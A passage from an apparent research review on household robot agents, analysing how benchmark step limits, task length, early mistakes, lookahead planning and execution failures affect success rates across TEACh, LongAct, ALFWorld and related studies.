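On Boil Potato, the agent's success rate was 20% and its weighted score was 2.7%, so its successful attempts took roughly seven times as many actions as the human ones. Humans averaged 105 actions, so the agent would have taken about 770, which is within TEACh's step limit. At the same ratio, making breakfast would take more than 2,000 actions, and the episode would reach the step limit and fail before the agent finished.

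### What a limit stands for in a home

Some limit on steps is reasonable because time matters in a real household and because some agents never decide to stop. If each action took two seconds, 1,000 actions would take 33 minutes, which is a long time to make a cup of coffee. LongAct's limit would let a robot travel 800 metres if it only moved forward. Yang and colleagues end episodes early on invalid actions and empty plans for a more practical reason, to save computation.

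The failed-action limit is harder to justify as a stand-in for breakage or safety. Farag and colleagues argue that avoiding failures matters for both efficiency and safety, and a robot that repeatedly misses a glass could knock it over. But AI2-THOR simplifies the physics of handling objects, and TEACh counts every failed action equally, even reaching for a mug from slightly too far away. It doesn't count slicing the wrong tomato as a failure, because the simulator accepts the action.

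*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) deliberately includes irreversible changes of this kind in its tasks to bring the benchmark closer to real use. In a home, one ruined ingredient or broken plate might matter more than 30 harmless failed actions, so a safety limit would need to count damage, including damage from actions that worked as intended.

The failed-action limit also penalises agents for problems with the simulator. Farag and colleagues note that positioning the agent correctly in AI2-THOR is difficult, even with programmed adjustments, and that the resulting failures do not reflect poor planning or recovery. A physical robot would have positioning problems too, but not necessarily with the same objects or at the same rate.

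However, removing the failed-action limit would reward agents for trying things at random until something worked. When Zhu and colleagues removed the part of HoloMind that monitors execution, the agent's average number of object interactions rose from 29 to 222 per episode, while humans needed about 57. LongAct's step limit does little to discourage this, because each interaction uses only one of the 16,000 steps. A failed-action limit that grew with the length of the task would allow more errors on long chores while still stopping an agent that was stuck.

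### How a different limit could change a ranking

The limit on failed actions can change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose two hypothetical agents each attempt 100 chores. The cautious one gives up easily and completes 30, never failing more than ten actions on any chore. The persistent one would complete 40 without a limit, but in 12 of those it succeeds only after its thirtieth failed action. Under TEACh's limit of 30 failures, the cautious agent wins by 30 to 28. Under a limit of 60, the persistent agent could win by 40 to 30.

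Path weighting also reversed rankings in the results of Farag and colleagues. In familiar rooms, their recovery method completed 66 of 181 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 64 with its o3-mini, but o3-mini had the higher weighted score, 21.2% to 20.6%. In unfamiliar rooms, a simpler method that asked GPT-4o to reason through each failure completed 27.5% of 612 tasks, compared with 22.1% without recovery, but its weighted score was lower, 14.0% to 14.5%.

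A shorter step limit can also hide differences between agents. Zhu and colleagues plotted progress over the first 1,500 steps of LongAct episodes that ran longer, and found that the stronger models' lead grew as the episodes went on. Stopping every episode after a few hundred steps would have made the models look more alike. Reporting success at several limits would be more informative than reporting it at one. It would often need no new runs, because the log of a long episode shows whether the agent finished within any lower step or failed-action limit.

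## Success rates compared across short and long tasks

TEACh is convenient for comparing short and long chores because one agent attempts all twelve types in the same simulator under the same limits. Farag and colleagues report results by type for the GPT-4o version of their agent, in rooms that appear in the training data. The agent gets object information directly from the simulator, so failures to recognise objects do not affect these figures.

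The action counts below are the human averages reported by Padmakumar and colleagues. The prediction uses the p^n formula to apply the error rate implied by Make Coffee to the other chores.

| Task type | Mean human actions | Success rate | Predicted from Make Coffee | Goal-condition success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water Plant | 52 | 73% | 68% | 73% |
| Make Coffee | 55 | 67% | – | 69% |
| Clean All X | 74 | 24% | 58% | 27% |
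| Put All X On Y | 82 | 73% | 55% | 82% |
| Boil Potato | 105 | 20% | 46% | 20% |
| Make Plate of Toast | 108 | 60% | 45% | 78% |
| N Slices of X in Y | 114 | 33% | 43% | 49% |
| Put All X in One Y | 116 | 40% | 43% | 50% |
| N Cooked X Slices in Y | 155 | 20% | 32% | 47% |
| Prepare Sandwich | 196 | 0% | 24% | 29% |
| Prepare Salad | 206 | 6% | 22% | 33% |
| Prepare Breakfast | 295 | 0% | 11% | 32% |

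Longer chores clearly have lower success rates overall. The rank correlation between length and success is −0.81, where −1 would mean that every longer chore had a lower success rate than every shorter one. But the three meals at the bottom account for much of this correlation. Without them it is −0.58, and among the eight chores between 52 and 116 actions it is −0.44, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with only eight points. The data are better evidence that meals are much harder than coffee than that success declines steadily with each added action.

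### Chores of similar length with different results

The agent succeeds at 24% of Clean All X tasks and 73% of Put All X On Y tasks, although the two differ in length by only eight human actions. Boil Potato and Make Plate of Toast are even closer in length, but the agent's success rate is 20% on Boil Potato and 60% on Make Plate of Toast.

The partial scores suggest why cleaning goes badly. The percentages for Clean All X fit 21 episodes, with five full successes and sixteen failures. The failures together received partial credit equal to three quarters of one success, so the agent seldom cleaned some of the objects and missed the rest. Errors that built up gradually would have left more tasks partly finished. A sink that is full, or that the agent can't reach from the right angle, would stop every object at the same point, and putting objects on a surface has no such bottleneck.

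Boil Potato has identical scores for partial and full success, as a chore with only one condition would. It was also one of the chores humans did worst on, so this agent's weaknesses aren't the only reason it is hard. Toast involves more routine fetching and carrying, which the agent seems to handle fairly well.

### Testing a constant error rate

The 67% success rate on Make Coffee implies an error rate of 0.73% per human action. At that rate, the agent should complete 22% of salads, but it completed 6%. If we account for variation in length within each chore, using the half-short, half-long approximation from the theory section, the prediction rises to about 27%.

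The same calculation for the other chores gives implied error rates from 0.4% for Put All X On Y to 1.9% for Clean All X. If errors were equally likely at every action, these rates would be roughly the same.

There are only about 15 episodes per type, though, and the salad result is probably one success in 17. With a true success rate of 22%, an agent would get one or none in 17 about 8% of the time. The coffee figure is also uncertain. It fits 12 successes in 18 episodes, which is compatible with a true rate from 41% to 87%. With a constant error rate, that range implies a salad success rate between 4% and 59%, so the salad result alone doesn't rule out a constant error rate.

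No single error rate per action fits the chores at both ends of the table. A rate of 1.6%, from the low end of the coffee range, would explain the results for the three meals. But it would also predict a success rate of 17% for toast, where the agent got 60%, and 27% for Put All X On Y, where it got 73%.

Longer chores can have lower success rates even if the agent doesn't become more error-prone as an episode goes on, because they have more objects to find, more conditions to meet and more difficult steps. Making a salad, for example, includes slicing tasks like N Slices of X in Y, at which the agent succeeds 33% of the time. If the results were independent, the agent would complete two such tasks in a row 11% of the time and three 4% of the time. The observed success rate for salads, 6%, lies between these. Slicing may be riskier than making coffee, which would explain the salad result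 without an added effect of length.

The more recent TEACh results in *Functional Cache Grafting* don't answer this question. They come from streams of tasks where object states or goals can change partway through, so the success rates can't be added to this table.

### Benchmarks that grade tasks by difficulty

Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader (2025), in *VESTABENCH*, tested agents on household tasks with safety requirements, such as turning the toaster off after use. One agent planned with GPT-4.1-mini and used the stronger GPT-4.1 to criticise its first attempt before trying again. The results below are for the 70 tasks with harmless instructions.

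| Complexity label | Tasks | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 21 | 81% | 67% |
| Medium | 37 | 73% | 49% |
| High | 12 | 67% | 33% |

The task completion rate falls only slightly, and one more success among the twelve hardest tasks would have raised their rate to 75%. The share of individual success conditions met was 84%, 76% and 83%, so it doesn't decline steadily either. The fall is much steeper when the agent must also meet every safety condition, which again makes it hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of having more conditions to meet. The labels describe complexity, not action counts, so the results don't provide an error rate per action.

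*ProcWorld* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closer to changing length alone. Its agents received text descriptions of multi-room houses and gave commands such as "go through the door". In one version, an agent could jump straight to any object in the house. In others, it could reach only places within 3 metres or 1.5 metres, so it had to explore. Each version used the same 3,600 tasks, and an attempt failed if it took more than 50 steps. The strongest models' average results were as follows.

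| Reach | Success rate | Mean steps, all attempts | Estimated steps, successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 81% | 18.5 | 11 |
| 3 metres | 38% | 36.8 | 15 |
| 1.5 metres | 19% | 43.4 | 16 |

The last column is an estimate that assumes every failed attempt used all 50 steps. On that assumption, the average rose mainly because more attempts ran out of steps, while successful attempts lengthened only from about 11 steps to 16. The agents may have succeeded mostly when the object was nearby. Some of the decline may therefore come from the 50-step limit, and some from the difficulty of searching a house the agent can't see all at once. The models were also fairly old, and the best of them was Qwen2.5-72B.

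In the 1.5-metre version, Qwen2.5-72B completed about 30% of tasks overall but almost none of the hardest types, which combine more movement with several changes to an object, such as cleaning and slicing it. These types are longer, but they also require more kinds of action.

A similar problem affects *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which compares robot control systems at three levels of task length and complexity. The gap between systems is small at the lowest level and widens at the higher ones. The paper attributes this to failures compounding over more steps, and says that a robot policy continues with the task if it doesn't detect a failed grasp. That explanation is plausible, but length and complexity increase together across the levels, so either could explain the widening gap.

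### LongAct: nine goals in one request

LongAct, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, measures how agents perform when every request combines several goals, but it has no short tasks for comparison. GPT-5 proposed objects and their desired states for each house, and human annotators turned these into household routines and wrote a checklist of how every relevant object should end up. Agents receive depth measurements and labels showing which parts of the image belong to which object, so the benchmark mostly tests planning and memory.

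The table compares vision-language models used alone with models inside HoloMind, a framework that adds planning, memory and a critic. A step is 25 centimetres of movement, a 30-degree turn or one interaction with an object.

| Agent | Goal-condition success | Full success | Navigation steps | Object interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 0.7% | 0% | 2,598 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B alone | 6.1% | 0% | 2,981 | 3.1 |
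| HoloMind, Qwen3-VL-2B | 7.2% | 0% | 844 | 4.8 |
| HoloMind, Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.5% | 3% | 1,896 | 30.6 |
| HoloMind, Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.2% | 15% | 1,692 | 28.7 |
| HoloMind, GPT-5-mini | 38.4% | 9% | 2,304 | 21.5 |
| HoloMind, GPT-5 | 59.0% | 16% | 1,982 | 25.3 |
| Human | 92.9% | 66.7% | 376 | 56.5 |

HoloMind makes a large difference. With it, a 2-billion-parameter model scores slightly higher than a 32-billion-parameter model alone. But the zero scores for models working alone are weak evidence that task length caused the failures. The 8B model touched an object about once in every four episodes, so it would probably have failed at a single goal too. There is no result for GPT-5 alone, so it is unclear how much of its 59% depends on HoloMind.

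Humans completed two thirds of the tasks. Zhu and colleagues write that people typically need more than 500 steps, but the human averages in their table add up to about 430. The two figures may cover different episodes or count steps differently. Going by the table, GPT-5 took 2,007 steps, between four and five times as many as the humans.

Almost all of that excess is movement, since GPT-5 handled objects less than half as often as humans did. This pattern would fit an agent that spends a long time searching and doesn't attempt some goals, although the averages can't confirm it.

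### Why 16% is higher than multiplication predicts

An agent with an independent 59% chance of achieving each of nine goals would achieve all nine about 0.9% of the time (0.59^9). GPT-5 achieved all nine in 16% of episodes, which would require about an 82% chance on each goal if the goals were independent.

The most likely explanation is that successes cluster in the easier episodes. If the agent has a 95% chance on each goal in a quarter of episodes and a 47% chance in the rest, its average per-goal success rate is still 59%, but it completes 16% of episodes, nearly all of them from the easy quarter. Humans also complete more episodes than the simple calculation gives, 67% compared with 52% (0.929^9).

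However, the comparison is only rough. Nine is an average, and requests with fewer goals are much easier to complete. The 59% is also a share of the objects on the checklist, not of the goals. A goal such as putting two pens in a mug involves more than one object, and losing the mug would make both placements fail. An object may also have to meet several conditions to count. This may be why GPT-5's overall 59.0% is lower than its scores on the four separately reported types of condition, which range from 60.0% for slicing to 82.9% for switching things on or off.

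Objects that start out in the right state seem unlikely to have inflated the partial scores, because the 8B model working alone did almost nothing and scored under 1%.

### How close the failures come

The gap between partial and full success appears in other recent benchmarks. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 100 simulated chores, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. Human demonstrations of the chores last about six minutes on average. The entry met an average of 44.6% of a chore's conditions and fully completed 27.3% of episodes.

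*Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (2026) includes two scenes where the agent must put away cosmetics to meet a 20-unit goal. Across 15 models and seven test conditions, average progress was 46.6% in one scene and 52.8% in the other, but full success was only 4.8% in each, or about five of the 105 combinations of model and condition. If each unit succeeded independently 46.6% of the time, all 20 would succeed less than once in a million attempts, so unit successes cluster here as well. Some of this clustering probably comes from pooling strong and weak models.

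A low success rate can result from either near misses or complete failures. Removing the full successes from the average partial score helps tell them apart.

| Test | Average partial score | Full success | Partial score of failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEACh, Farag and colleagues | 50% | 36% | 22% |
| BEHAVIOR 2026, Larchenko and colleagues | 45% | 27% | 24% |
| LongAct, HoloMind with GPT-5 | 59% | 16% | 51% |
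| Cosmetics scene with more progress | 53% | 5% | 50% |
| LongAct, humans | 93% | 67% | 79% |

GPT-5's failed attempts in LongAct still complete about half of the task, while failed attempts in TEACh and BEHAVIOR complete less than a quarter on average. Some of this difference comes from scoring, because a task with one condition allows no partial credit. The score also weights all conditions equally, though the last unmet one may be the hardest.

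*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a simulated figure must find a place to sit and sit down. Google's Gemini 4 Argon found the target in seven of eight episodes, and in seven it came within 20 centimetres and issued a sit command, but it never succeeded. Claude Fable never found the target, and its success rate was also zero. In the study's household tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used up the allotted budget in all eleven of its failures, so those scores also depend on the study's limit.

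Success rates are especially uninformative when every model fails. *PAIR* (2026) tests vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into robot movements, on smart-home requests averaging 9.9 subtasks. All six versions failed all 120 episodes. If the subtasks were independent, even a model with a two-thirds chance of completing each one could plausibly have failed every episode. The subtask results show a much more basic problem. Robots placed objects successfully only 1.2% of the time, and they usually failed because they had already failed to pick up the object or open the appliance door. The models also failed when given correct plans, so long-horizon planning was not the only obstacle.

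The choice of measure can make the same results look better. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which also uses the BEHAVIOR tasks, reports both how many tasks its system completed at least once in ten attempts and the ordinary success rate. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would get credit for about 65% of tasks under the first measure.

Changing the agent can also raise scores without shortening the task. Larchenko and colleagues gave 14 of the BEHAVIOR chores to an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the robot through tools for observing and moving. It averaged 63.9% partial credit, compared with 10.8% for their trained robot policy. They chose chores on which Astra had done better in trials, and it began each episode with a record of its own practice on similar chores, so the gain would probably be smaller on a random selection. But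 both attempted the same chores, so length alone can't explain the policy's low scores.

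## Controlled experiments on task length and early mistakes

Chores such as making coffee and making a salad differ in more than length, so comparing them can't show what length alone does. To isolate length, an experiment has to repeat steps of the same kind and difficulty, keep the model and its information the same, and allow enough steps to finish the longer version. It should also score each step separately, because overall success falls with length even at a constant error rate and so can't show whether the agent gets worse as it goes on.

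Measuring the effect of early mistakes requires a further control, because they tend to happen in harder rooms, where the agent would make more mistakes later anyway. The experimenter therefore has to introduce the mistake deliberately and compare the result with an otherwise identical episode without it. No study of household chores seems to meet all these conditions, but some experiments with text come close.

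### A long task with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Turn 50 involves the same operations as turn 2, although the totals tend to grow, which may make later additions slightly harder.

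All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, that chance would be 86%. Per-turn accuracy also fell as the task went on, even though the scoring ignored errors carried over from earlier totals.

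The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate than on the first turn, so length alone lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but they also got worse with more errors.

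Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a list of wrong answers is likely to continue with another. In the recovery formula, each error left in the record would raise q for later steps.

Reasoning removed the effect of earlier mistakes in this task. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. The models could ignore them because the conversation still contained every word, so they could work out the total again from the beginning. However, a robot that has put a mug in the wrong place can't use its instructions to work out where the mug is.

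Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single response. When Sinha and colleagues supplied all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large models answering without reasoning managed six at most. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. But the task was a single long calculation, with no actions or new observations.

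For models without reasoning, deleting all but the latest few turns helped, because the task requires only the last total. But a household agent with such a short memory would forget which plates it had washed. Asking models to recheck their totals worked less well. Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of context, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

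### When past errors still mislead a reasoning model

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that reasoning doesn't always protect a model from wrong solutions in its context. They showed eleven reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and asked them to check these before solving it themselves. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, one wrong solution cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 41%. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on those problems, but on 13 problems from the 2025 contest it fell from 88% to 82%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 94% to 90%. Telling the open-weight models that the solution was wrong didn't restore their accuracy.

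The two results are compatible because the wrong answers in the dictionary task belong to earlier steps, whereas those supplied by Cheng and colleagues were failed attempts at the problem the model had to solve. Moving on to the next subgoal is closer to the dictionary task, while retrying a failed pickup is closer to Cheng and colleagues' setup. Reasoning may therefore protect an agent least when it is trying to recover from a mistake.

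Planted errors may also exaggerate the problem. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) distinguishes mistakes a model was already likely to make from mistakes it would not otherwise have made. When the model was already likely to make the mistake, it was less likely to repeat it if the failed move was kept in the record than if it was deleted, although repeats remained common. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), an earlier study of small models that call software tools, replacing the text of a failed call with a description of the failure eliminated exact repeats.

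An error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested Qwen3-8B without reasoning on a 400-step bookkeeping task that included counting the records. Across 20 runs, totaling 8,000 steps, the model never miscounted. Serval then altered the model's own record at about step 100 so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model went on adding one correctly to the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count preceded every message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

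In another part of Serval's task, the model had to recognise codes it had seen before. Its error rate rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. But the questions also got harder, because codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier could only come up late in the task, so the overall rise doesn't isolate the effect of length. For codes last seen 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed no more repeats in the second half than in the first. However, it wrongly flagged many more new codes as repeats, so harder questions don't explain all of the rise in errors.

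### Early wrong turns and lookahead

The dictionary task involves no choices, so it can't show what happens when an agent commits to a bad plan. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with questions that an agent answers by following links through a network of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Each question came with a section of the network containing at least one route to the answer. The agent could see every available link and where it led, so missing information could not explain a failure.

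The experiments changed only how the agent chose its next link, keeping the language model and the rest of the system the same. The step-by-step policy scores each link by how promising it looks and takes the best one. Beam search keeps the eight best partial routes, ranked by the sum of these same scores. Lookahead simulates two steps for each candidate link and chooses the link with the best total.

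An agent told to slice bread might give a high score to picking up the bread. Simulating the next step would show that the agent then has no free hand for the knife.

Wang, Wu and colleagues propose the fourth policy, FLARE. Before each move, it simulates 16 routes of up to three steps and uses a language model to compare whole routes. It assigns each route's score to the links along it, takes the best first link, and plans again from the new position.

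| Measure | Step-by-step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after a first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

A trap is a link that scores well but leads to a point where the answer is much further away or unreachable. The step-by-step policy uses the same scores, so its high trap rate follows partly from the definition. The trap test also probably covers unusually hard questions, because an agent that took a trap 55.6% of the time and recovered from 5.4% of errors could answer at most about 47% of questions, yet the step-by-step policy averaged 64% across the three question sets even with the smallest model.

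Under the step-by-step and beam-search policies, most runs left the correct path within the first few decisions. Lookahead kept more runs on the correct path for longer. Success also depended on when the first error occurred. Step-by-step and beam-search runs rarely reached the answer after an early error, while lookahead runs recovered from some errors at every position. This comparison isn't fully controlled, because a hard question can both cause an early error and make recovery difficult.

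Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore also fixed the first move. The policies performed about equally well when forced to start with a correct link, and all of them failed when forced into a trap. This is good evidence that the first choice caused the differences between policies. It also suggests that lookahead helps mainly by avoiding traps, since the policy that used it couldn't escape them either. But because a trap by definition puts the answer far away or out of reach, the experiment can't show how harmful an ordinary early mistake is.

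Recovery rates are much higher in some other settings. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop programs, and found that the agents fixed 725 of them (52%) without help. The paper counts an error as fixed once the agent has corrected it, for example by moving text out of the wrong box, even if the task later fails. The figures in the table count a recovery only if the final answer is correct.

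The routes in the network were also very short. One question set needs one or two links and another typically needs two to four, so these experiments are better evidence about early choices than about chores with a hundred actions. Accuracy fell as the number of links rose, and more slowly with lookahead, but questions with longer routes may be harder in other ways.

### What lookahead costs

FLARE used about 21,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per question. Without its limit on the number of candidate actions, it needed 61,000 tokens to reach the same accuracy. Simulating 16 three-step routes before every action of a 117-action chore would require about 5,600 simulated steps. Planning over subgoals would require far fewer, but the agent would still have to predict the outcome of each subgoal.

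Short lookahead also misses distant consequences. Wang, Wu and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an agent's losses grow in proportion to T/(k + 1), where T is the task's length and k is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. For example, an agent boiling a potato might choose a pot that is too big for the sink. If the sink is ten actions away, looking three actions ahead would not reveal the problem.

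FLARE did help in ALFWorld, a text version of ALFRED's household tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, an agent that reasoned and acted one step at a time completed 61.3% of 200 tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. The first irreversible error also came later with FLARE. An agent trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4% without building a search tree, so explicit lookahead isn't the only way to get this improvement.

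### Making the same tasks longer

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used more realistic tasks and made them longer. They define length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so wasted actions don't count. They either inserted necessary steps into a task, such as checking permissions before changing a file, or joined several separate tasks into one request. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, although some figure captions name older models.

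Performance on website tasks collapsed after very small extensions, while performance on operating-system and database tasks held up for longer. Part of the first drop may be an artefact of task selection. For websites and operating systems, Wang, Bai and colleagues started only with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the score could fall on a second attempt even on unchanged tasks.

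The embodied test used two simulated robot arms and three coloured cubes. These are the success rates at its four lengths.

| Length | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 93% | 96% |
| Second | 41% | 26% |
| Third | 26% | 11% |
| Longest | 7% | 4% |

If each increase in length added one independent subtask as easy as the first, GPT-5-mini would still succeed on 74% of the longest tasks. Its actual success rate falls far too steeply to fit that assumption, even though the percentages appear to come from only 27 attempts per cell.

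Rising error rates are one possible reason, but the longer tasks also allow new kinds of mistakes. In one published log, an arm grasps a cube and then tries to grasp a second without letting go of the first, which can't happen when there is only one cube to move.

The test leaves out most of what makes a body hard to control. The model did not need to perceive anything because the prompt gave the position of every cube, and it could not notice or correct errors because it wrote its whole plan before the arms moved.

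Wang, Bai and colleagues used a language model to sort failures into seven categories: changes in the environment, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions, planning errors, forgotten constraints, limited memory, and accumulated errors from earlier steps. In a check on 40 failures, the model's agreement with a human was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 between two humans.

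Planning errors made up 94.9% of the embodied failures, which is unsurprising because the model only writes a plan. Accumulated errors appeared only in operating-system tasks, where they made up 0.1% of failures. This low rate doesn't show that early mistakes are harmless, because the labelling rules favour the immediate cause at the point where a run goes wrong. A chain of errors therefore tends to be labelled according to its first error.

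### Tests with models from late 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated these three experiments with the strongest models of late 2026, but scores on newer benchmarks are still lower for longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D worlds in which a chain of mechanical events must run correctly. With 13 events, GPT-6 Astra and a version of Claude Fable 5.1 running in the Claude Code tool scored about a fifth of what they scored on short chains. GPT-6 Astra's score fell least when it ran in OpenAI's Codex tool, so the software around a model affects how much its performance drops with length. But the long and short chains are different tasks, so differences other than length may explain some of the drop.

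*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of 77 long command-line tasks, provides some indirect evidence on repetition. In the first 40 steps of the longer runs, 28% of GPT-6 Astra's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This may mean that newer models are less likely to get stuck, though repeating a command is often sensible.

### From text to a body

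Past errors should in some ways be less of a problem for a robot, because it can look at the kitchen counter again, while the dictionary task gives the model no outside check on its total. A clear view of the mug could work like Serval's reminder, which corrected the count almost at once. However, Serval's reminder was always accurate, while a camera may miss a mug behind a pot or show a dirty one as clean.

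Many household agents also show the language model fewer of its own mistakes. The coffee plan in the first section has 39 actions but only 11 subgoals. At that ratio, a chore of 117 actions has about 33 subgoals, far fewer than the 100 turns at which Sinha and colleagues measured self-conditioning. When Farag and colleagues' system queries its model about a failure, it supplies a log of relevant objects, which may limit the effect further. Self-conditioning seems more likely in AsgardBench, where the model receives its action history after every action. Sinha and colleagues estimate that 48% of annotated ALFWorld failures resemble self-conditioning, but an agent may also repeat a mistake because the original obstacle is still there.

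Embodied tasks differ from conversations mainly in that a mistake can remain in the environment as well as in the agent's history. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the planted-error experiments had no environment, so they could not separate the effects of the two. If an agent has put a dirty mug in the coffee machine, deleting the mistake from its history leaves the mug there and removes the agent's reason to take it out.

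Irreversible actions make early choices matter more, as the forced traps did. Real kitchens contain these traps too, such as slicing the only tomato when the recipe needs it whole. The benefit of lookahead is less certain to carry over to robots, because Wang, Wu and colleagues gave their agent exact knowledge of where each link led, while a robot would have to predict whether its grip will hold and what is inside a closed cupboard.

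A household version of these experiments would be fairly simple to run in a simulator. An agent could wash one, five or twenty identical plates in the same kitchen, with limits that grow with the number of plates. In some runs the experimenter would dirty a clean plate again, and in others would leave the plate clean but add a false failure to the agent's record. Comparing error rates on the remaining plates would separate the effects of task length, a change in the kitchen and a record of failure.

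## What failure logs show

A good plan can still fail in execution, so a low success rate doesn't show how much of the problem is planning. Several research groups have sorted their agents' failures by cause, which gives a rough idea of planning's share. These logs are weaker evidence than controlled experiments because nobody reran the failed episodes with the suspected cause removed.

### Failed subgoals in TEACh

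Farag and colleagues found that 19.5% of the subgoals in their agent's initial plans failed. The table gives the reasons for all execution failures in rooms that appear in TEACh's training data.

| Reason | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Object not found | 41.1% |
| Bad position for reaching the object | 32.2% |
| Picking up an object with a full hand | 4.7% |
| Placing an object with an empty hand | 3.4% |
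| Slicing without a knife | 2.1% |
| Other | 16.5% |

The only clear planning mistakes here are missed preconditions, such as a full hand or no knife, which add up to about 10%. That figure may be too high. If the agent fails to pick up a mug, its next attempt to place the mug will fail because its hand is empty, even though the plan was correct.

However, some failures counted as missing objects were probably planning mistakes. The planner might send the agent to pick up a potato without first opening the fridge, and Farag and colleagues note that it tended to leave out such steps even when the conversation gave the object's location. In other cases the plan was reasonable, but TEACh's random placement put the potato somewhere the agent had no reason to look.

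Positioning failures come mostly from the executor and the simulator. In the published examples, the agent can't open a microwave above it, pick up a knife from the sink, or turn on a tap right in front of it.

Missing objects account for 41% of failed subgoals but only 17% of failed chores, because one missing object can make several subgoals fail in the same chore.

### Why more chores succeed than the subgoal rate implies

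Farag and colleagues' example plan for serving a slice of lettuce in a bowl has 12 subgoals. If each subgoal failed independently 19.5% of the time, the plan would run without a failure only 7% of the time (0.805^12). Yet the agent completed 24.9% of chores with no recovery method. If failures were independent, plans would succeed at that rate if they had about six subgoals, which is short for TEACh, where even the coffee plan in the first section has 11.

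Failures therefore probably cluster in particular episodes. A 12-subgoal plan would have 2.3 failures on average. If a quarter of plans had none, the rest would average about three. A single missing knife could cause three failures, because the agent would fail to find it, fail to pick it up and fail to slice the lettuce.

Some failures also occur on steps the chore didn't need, such as washing a clean mug. GPT-4o judged 34% of the failed subgoals unimportant. Leaving these out lowers the failure rate to 12.9% and raises the predicted success rate for 12 subgoals to 19%, much closer to the actual figure. But this adjustment depends heavily on which model judges the subgoals. In runs with other models, Llama-3.1-8B judged 58% of failed subgoals unimportant and Qwen2.5-7B judged 75% unimportant. GPT-4o had written the plans, which may have made it more likely to rate their steps as important.

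The comparison isn't exact, because the 19.5% comes from runs with recovery and the 24.9% from runs without it, although both used the same initial plans.

### Unmet goals in LongAct

Zhu and colleagues used a language model to label why each of 301 items on LongAct's checklists was still unmet at the end of an episode. They do not describe checking these labels against human judgement.

| Category | Share | What it covers |
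|---|---|---|
| Execution | 46.3% | Failing to reach the right position, or handling an object incorrectly |
| Task planning | 27.7% | Splitting the request into the wrong goals, or ordering them wrongly |
| Perception and memory | 26.0% | The four subtypes below |
| – Unrecalled | 10.7% | The agent had recorded the object but did not retrieve it |
| – Mismatch | 9.7% | It retrieved the wrong object or location |
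| – Absent | 4.0% | It never discovered the object |
| – Partial | 1.7% | It retrieved only part of what it needed |

The paper doesn't define the four subtypes individually, so their descriptions here are an interpretation of its general account of memory errors. In execution, handling objects caused more trouble than navigation.

Memory errors were common even when object labels were accurate. The label "mug" isn't enough when identifying the mug the user meant may depend on its colour or on the objects next to it.

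Undiscovered objects made up 4% of failures in LongAct, compared with 41% for missing objects in TEACh. The TEACh agent searched only the places mentioned in the conversation, while the LongAct agent could also explore likely containers. The two studies also count different things, so one missing knife can produce several failed subgoals in one study but may affect only one checklist item in the other.

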